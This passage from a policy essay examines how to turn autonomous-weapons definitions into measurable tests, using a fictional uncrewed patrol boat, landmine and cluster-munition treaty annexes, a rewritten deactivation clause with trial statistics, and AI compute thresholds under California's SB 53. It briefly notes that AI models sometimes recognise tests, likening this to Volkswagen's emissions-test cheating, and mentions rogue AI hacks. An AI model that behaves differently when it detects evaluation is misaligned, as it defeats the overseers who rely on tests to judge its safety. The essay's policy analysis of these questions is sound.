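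The more serious problem is that approval came afterwards. If later approval can excuse a breach, a machine fails the test only when its commander disapproves of the result. That may be acceptable for an ambulance, where waiting for radio contact could kill the patient. It would be much harder to accept for a weapon that is authorised to destroy two targets, destroys three while out of contact, and gets approval for the third an hour later.

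As it stands, the proposal lowers the requirement, because it drops the ability to intervene and puts no firm limit in its place. A commander could supply one by stating which limits the machine may relax when communications fail and which it may never relax. Breaching a limit it may never relax would count as a failure, whatever the commander thought of it later. The mission could still continue with a jammed radio, which is the proposal's main advantage.

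Current tests also cannot measure everything the proposal requires. Mission command depends on the commander and subordinate understanding a mission in the same way. Hepworth and colleagues say researchers have measured this only by questioning the human, and that nobody has defined what understanding would mean for the machine.

### One patrol boat under all the definitions

Consider a fictional armed patrol boat with no crew.

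- It guards 40 square kilometres of sea for 12 hours and may fire at most twice. Its software enforces these limits.
- It fires at any craft that it classifies as one particular navy's fast attack boat.
- In 300 daytime trials it never fired at a fishing boat. Nobody ran trials at night.
- An operator on shore gets 15 seconds' warning before each shot and can veto it. Every veto in the trials worked. If the radio link fails, the boat fires without waiting, because the manufacturer set it up that way.
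- The officer who launches it has read the trial report and signed a form accepting responsibility. The officer's orders to the boat are to stop attack boats and spare fishing boats.

One night the link fails, and the boat sinks an approaching craft that turns out to be an enemy attack boat.

| Definition | By day, link working | At night, link down | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Passes for fishing boats | Fails, since nobody has demonstrated it | What the boat does when it meets a fishing boat at night |
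| Tracing | Probably passes | Unclear | Whether the officer knew about the firing setting and the lack of night trials |
| Four properties | Probably passes, to some degree | Unclear | Whether night is inside the boat's domain, and who answers for shots during an outage |
| van Diggelen and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | How much freedom the boat has in deciding what an attack boat is |
| ICRC limits | Passes | Passes | Whether the limits are tight enough for the local traffic |
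| Meaningful human command | Passes | Unclear | Whether the orders allowed firing without a link |
| Liu and Xu | Probably fails | Fails | None |

The definitions mostly agree about the daytime case. Liu and Xu disagree because they want a person to make the final decision whenever someone deploys an autonomous weapon, and this boat fires if the operator does nothing. The tracking verdict is also limited, because the trials covered fishing boats but not surrendering crews, whom the law also protects. Nobody checked what the boat does when a crew raises a white flag.

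The verdicts differ more at night, even though the boat sank a legitimate target. Perhaps its cameras can't make out fishing nets in the dark, so it classifies every fast-moving craft as an attack boat. It would then have been right for the wrong reason, like the software that looked for snow. The ICRC's limits wouldn't reveal this, because the boat stayed in its area, finished on time and fired once.

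The navy could obtain most of the missing facts. Night trials with fishing boats would settle the main question about tracking, give the officer results to understand, and show whether 40 square kilometres is too large an area when the sea is crowded with fishing boats. A written order about lost communications would settle the verdict on command. To decide the third of the four properties, the navy would have to say who answers for shots during an outage. The boat would fail if that were the operator, who can't do anything while the link is down. It might pass if the officer were responsible, provided that the officer knew about the setting and could have changed it.

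Liu and Xu disagree with Hepworth and colleagues about whether a person has to make the decision to fire each time. No trial would settle this, because they could still disagree after agreeing on every fact about the boat.

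## Writing tests into law, and what precision costs

Governments have often agreed on how to measure weapons while disagreeing about much else. For example, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, restricts landmines and booby traps. Its Technical Annex sets limits in grams, days and percentages.

### Mines, cluster munitions and chemicals

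Under the annex, an anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as 8 grams of iron would. No more than 10% of mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. These mines must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of those (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

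A tester could use these figures almost as they stand, but the annex doesn't set a sample size, so a government can test only 50 mines and still say it has complied. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 requires testing 2,995 mines without a failure, and each has to lie in the ground for 120 days.

Governments got these numbers by making concessions. They could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years, and hand-laid mines inside a fenced and guarded area don't have to self-destruct. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible". When the parties later discussed stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines, the most controversial issues were "detectability" and "active life", according to a 2006 UNODA record. The parties had already set numbers for both properties for anti-personnel mines.

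The figures have lasted, but many governments soon decided that they weren't enough. A mine set to destroy itself on day 30 can still kill a farmer before then. The separate Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that pass the 1996 tests. Its drafters also removed the word "primarily" from the definition. The 1996 text covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a manufacturer could argue that a mine was meant mainly for vehicles.

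The convention's rules on incendiary weapons still have that problem. The rules cover only munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people (Ibbotson and Shang, 2025). White phosphorus munitions fall outside the definition because their main purpose is to make smoke or light, although they can burn people severely. China's proposal to cover only autonomous weapons "designed primarily to cause death to persons" would have created a similar gap.

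The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions relies on things an inspector can count and weigh. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. This exception was written for weapons like the sensor-fused shell that Article 36 used as an example in 2013.

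None of the conditions limits the failure rate, even though one stated aim of the exception is to avoid the danger from unexploded submunitions. Failure rates measured in tests can be misleading. Israel's M85 submunition, which had a self-destruct mechanism, failed about 1% of the time or less in tests, but clearance experts estimated a rate closer to 10% in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. Counting submunitions is more reliable, though the limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a shell with nine is hardly safer than one with ten. The definition seems to have worked well among the states that joined, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The parties to the CCW spent nearly seven weeks of 2008 negotiating their own text on cluster munitions and failed to agree.

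The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists of specific chemicals. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This definition covers chlorine, an industrial chemical on none of the lists, and poisons nobody has invented yet. The lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, for permitted purposes such as research on protection.

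The parties can change the lists without renegotiating the treaty. A change recommended by the convention's executive council passes unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. In November 2019 the parties made their first change to the lists, adding Novichok agents, and it took effect in June 2020. That is slow for an easy procedure, but the general ban covered the agents throughout. A broad ban has its own drawback, as when American prosecutors used the statute implementing it against Carol Anne Bond.

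### The deactivation clause, rewritten

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", or that they destroy or disable themselves. A testable version might read as follows.

> An authorised person can stop the weapon at any time from launch until ten seconds before impact. The weapon stops within five seconds of the command in at least 99% of trials, shown with 95% confidence under each condition listed in the annex. It counts as stopped when it can no longer strike anything without a new order. If it loses contact with its operator for 60 seconds, it stops by itself.

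All these thresholds are illustrative. The rewrite also removes the "and/or" that let a self-destruct timer replace a person's command.

To find how many trials this takes, suppose the weapon's true success rate is exactly 99%. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants a weapon this poor, or a worse one, to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

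So the weapon must stop in time in 299 trials without a failure. The chance is 0.05004 with 298 trials, just above the 0.05 limit, and about 0.0495 with 299.

This is hard on good weapons as well as bad ones.

| True success rate | Chance of 299 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 74% |

A weapon that fails half as often as the rule allows would therefore fail the test more than three times in four. A fairer version allows one failure in 473 trials. It gives the same 95% confidence, and a weapon with a 99.9% success rate passes it 92% of the time, but the ministry has to pay for 174 more trials.

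The number of trials also grows with the number of conditions. If the annex lists open country, a town, heavy rain, radio jamming and several weapons flying at once, the tester needs 299 successes in each, or 1,495 in total. Pooling the conditions into one set of 299 trials would require less testing, but a weapon that often fails to respond to commands under jamming could pass if only ten of those trials involved jamming.

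A manufacturer could also keep repeating the test until the weapon passes. A weapon with a true success rate of exactly 99% has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The annex should therefore require manufacturers to register each test beforehand and report all the results. Operators would need a separate test with planted errors, because the stop test can't show whether they would notice a reason to stop.

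The sentence on lost contact would probably cause the most trouble in negotiations. An enemy could disable any weapon that complied with it by jamming the signal, but without the sentence, a weapon could carry on for hours with nobody able to call it off. The phrase "in a timely manner" doesn't settle whether a weapon must stop when it loses contact.

### A threshold of 10^26 operations

California's SB 53 already uses exact numbers, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, as the National Law Review reports. Computing power has an advantage as a legal test because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while dangerous abilities can be tested only once a model exists.

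But computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, and it has become a weaker one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

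A fixed threshold for computing power covers less each year when algorithms improve. Suppose, as an invented figure, that improvements cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. In two years, a model could match the abilities of one that needs 10^26 operations today while using only 10^26 / 4², or about 6 × 10^24, which is a sixteenth of the legal threshold.

A developer below the threshold may still be subject to parts of the law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. But that developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, so releasing a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations wouldn't trigger this duty.

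The number is also hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an outside expert might have concluded that a model was over the threshold when it wasn't. No one could have found the mistake without Anthropic's records.

One alternative is to measure a model's pretraining loss, which reflects how well it predicts text before later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code,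 so a company could stay within a limit on loss and put more effort into that stage.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other evidence. This discretion allows the Act to cover models that the threshold alone would miss, but it leaves developers somewhat less certain whether their models will be designated.

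### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the 10^26 threshold a rule and "timely manner" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Drivers can know a speed limit before they set out, but if their duty is to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and apply, so a rule tends to be better when the same question comes up often.

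As a simplified version, let R be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the cost of applying the standard to one case and r the cost of applying the rule. The rule is cheaper over n cases if

n(s − r) > R

Suppose agreeing on a number costs $10 million more in negotiation and research than adopting an open standard, but cuts the cost of each decision from $60,000 to $10,000. The number recovers that extra cost after 200 decisions. If only 30 types of weapon will ever need a legal review on some point, an open standard is cheaper. A number is probably cheaper for limits on search area and duration, because commanders have to apply them at every launch and an army may launch thousands of loitering munitions in a year.

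The calculation leaves out the harm from wrong answers, and a rule set in advance gets some unforeseen cases wrong. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the narrower law Governor Newsom signed after vetoing an earlier bill didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, considers that a mistake. A looser law might have covered the incident, but companies would have found it harder to work out in advance what they had to report.

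Kaplow also assumes that someone eventually applies the standard. European courts did this for automated decisions, and later companies could learn from the Uber and SCHUFA rulings. No court is likely to do the same for "timely manner" in a UN report on weapons. Governments avoid the work of writing a rule, and then nobody decides what the standard requires. The case for numbers therefore seems to me stronger in arms control than in ordinary domestic law.

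### When people aim at the test

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The threshold gives developers a reason to stop training just below it, for example at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, to avoid a legal duty. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and better algorithms are enough to explain its figures.

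In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The official test was precise enough that two laboratories would have agreed on the result. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

A weapon could recognise a test range from its coordinates just as easily, and AI models sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to. Testers can make this harder by choosing the test locations and conditions after the manufacturer has handed over the system. If they have access to logs from real use, they can also compare those with the test results.

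### Software that outsiders can't inspect

An inspector can open a shell and count its submunitions, but opening a drone reveals much less about what its software will do. Türkiye, for one, rejects any duty to share the code. The December draft made even the voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews subject to "national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information".

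These restrictions have some justification, because an enemy who knew exactly how a munition recognises a tank could disguise tanks to defeat it. Access would also solve only part of the problem, since an army can replace the software the day after an inspection.

A digital fingerprint could help detect whether software was replaced after testing. A hash function turns a file into a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A government could deposit the code for the software it tested without revealing the software. After an accident, an inspector with access to the weapon could compute the code again from its software and check whether the two match, but without that access the check would be impossible. A match would show that the weapon carried the tested version, though not that this version was safe.

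The CCW has no inspectors to do this. Its parties have been unable to agree even to start negotiating a compliance mechanism, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The mines protocol requires consultation and annual reports instead.

AI companies face the same conflict between secrecy and verification, and some have let outsiders review private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of AI research ability. METR got answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where private evidence had informed its conclusions, so that readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

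Anthropic plans to go further, promising in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. California's law also gives public bodies a part in checking. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. A similar arrangement for weapons is much harder to imagine, because it would need inspectors whom rival armies trust with their software.

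### Keeping a test current

Four remedies for these costs address different problems.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Annex with easier amendment | Numbers that technology has overtaken | Someone can use the same procedure to weaken them |
| Fixed review dates | Nobody looking at the numbers again | Nobody has to act on the review |
| Agreed test scenarios | Assessors imagining different situations | No agreed right answer, and makers can prepare for known scenarios |
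| Published record of each term | Forgotten purposes and unnoticed changes | Governments can refuse to fill it in honestly |

California chose to review its definition of a covered developer regularly rather than make it easy to amend. The California State Assembly records that an amendment to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes in annual reports, the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

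*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell early and simply if a definition covers them, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible but favour different tests. Training computation is known early, while tests of a finished model's abilities are easier for outsiders to repeat and give more information about the danger. The department could recommend both, using training computation as an early warning and testing abilities before release.

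A recommendation has no legal effect until legislators pass it, and a change in California wouldn't automatically carry over to New York and Illinois, which have their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, which is quicker but gives officials more power over who has to comply.

Test scenarios address another weakness, the vagueness of "context-appropriate". *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, catalogues military situations in two fictional conflicts, one between the states Alpha and Beta and one between Alpha and an armed group. Each scenario gives the mission, the intended targets and some ways an autonomous weapon might take part. It also includes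 favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of variables such as civilian presence or the state of communications.

Users can start with a weapon and ask whether they could use it lawfully in a scenario, or start with the scenario and work out what the weapon would need. The second method could produce the five-second limit in the rewritten clause. Suppose a bus approaches the target at 15 metres per second and the operator can first see it 150 metres away, ten seconds before it arrives. If the operator takes five seconds to notice the bus and decide to stop the attack, five seconds remain for the stop command to take effect. In fog, where the bus appears at 90 metres, only one second would remain.

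The compendium is a tool for discussion, and turning it into a test would take more work. Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately draw no legal conclusions, so it doesn't provide correct answers. They also leave out particular weapons, national doctrine and rules of engagement, and ask users to label any details they add. If two governments reached different verdicts, they could use the labels to see whether they had interpreted the law differently or assumed different weapons. For a pass/fail test, the parties would have to fix those details and agree on the required behaviour. They would also need to keep some versions of the test unpublished, or manufacturers could tune their software to the published ones.

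The easiest remedy would be a published record of each term's purpose, its test, and the body responsible for answering questions and proposing changes. An entry for the rewritten clause might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Deactivation |
| Purpose | Let a person call off an attack when circumstances change |
| Test | Stop within five seconds; 299 trials without a failure in each listed condition |
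| What a pass doesn't show | That the operator would notice a reason to stop |
| Owner | A technical committee of the parties |
| Next review | Two years after adoption, or after any reported failure to stop |
| Changes | Old and new wording, the date, who asked and why |

Parties to the mines protocol must already report annually on topics that include their steps to meet its technical requirements, so a record of this kind wouldn't be wholly new to the convention. Governments might leave the "why" blank when the real reason is that a test would catch one of their own weapons. A blank would still show everyone that a term had gone unexplained, as "reliable" did in September 2026. The record would also permanently preserve the chair's explanation of "specific group of targets".
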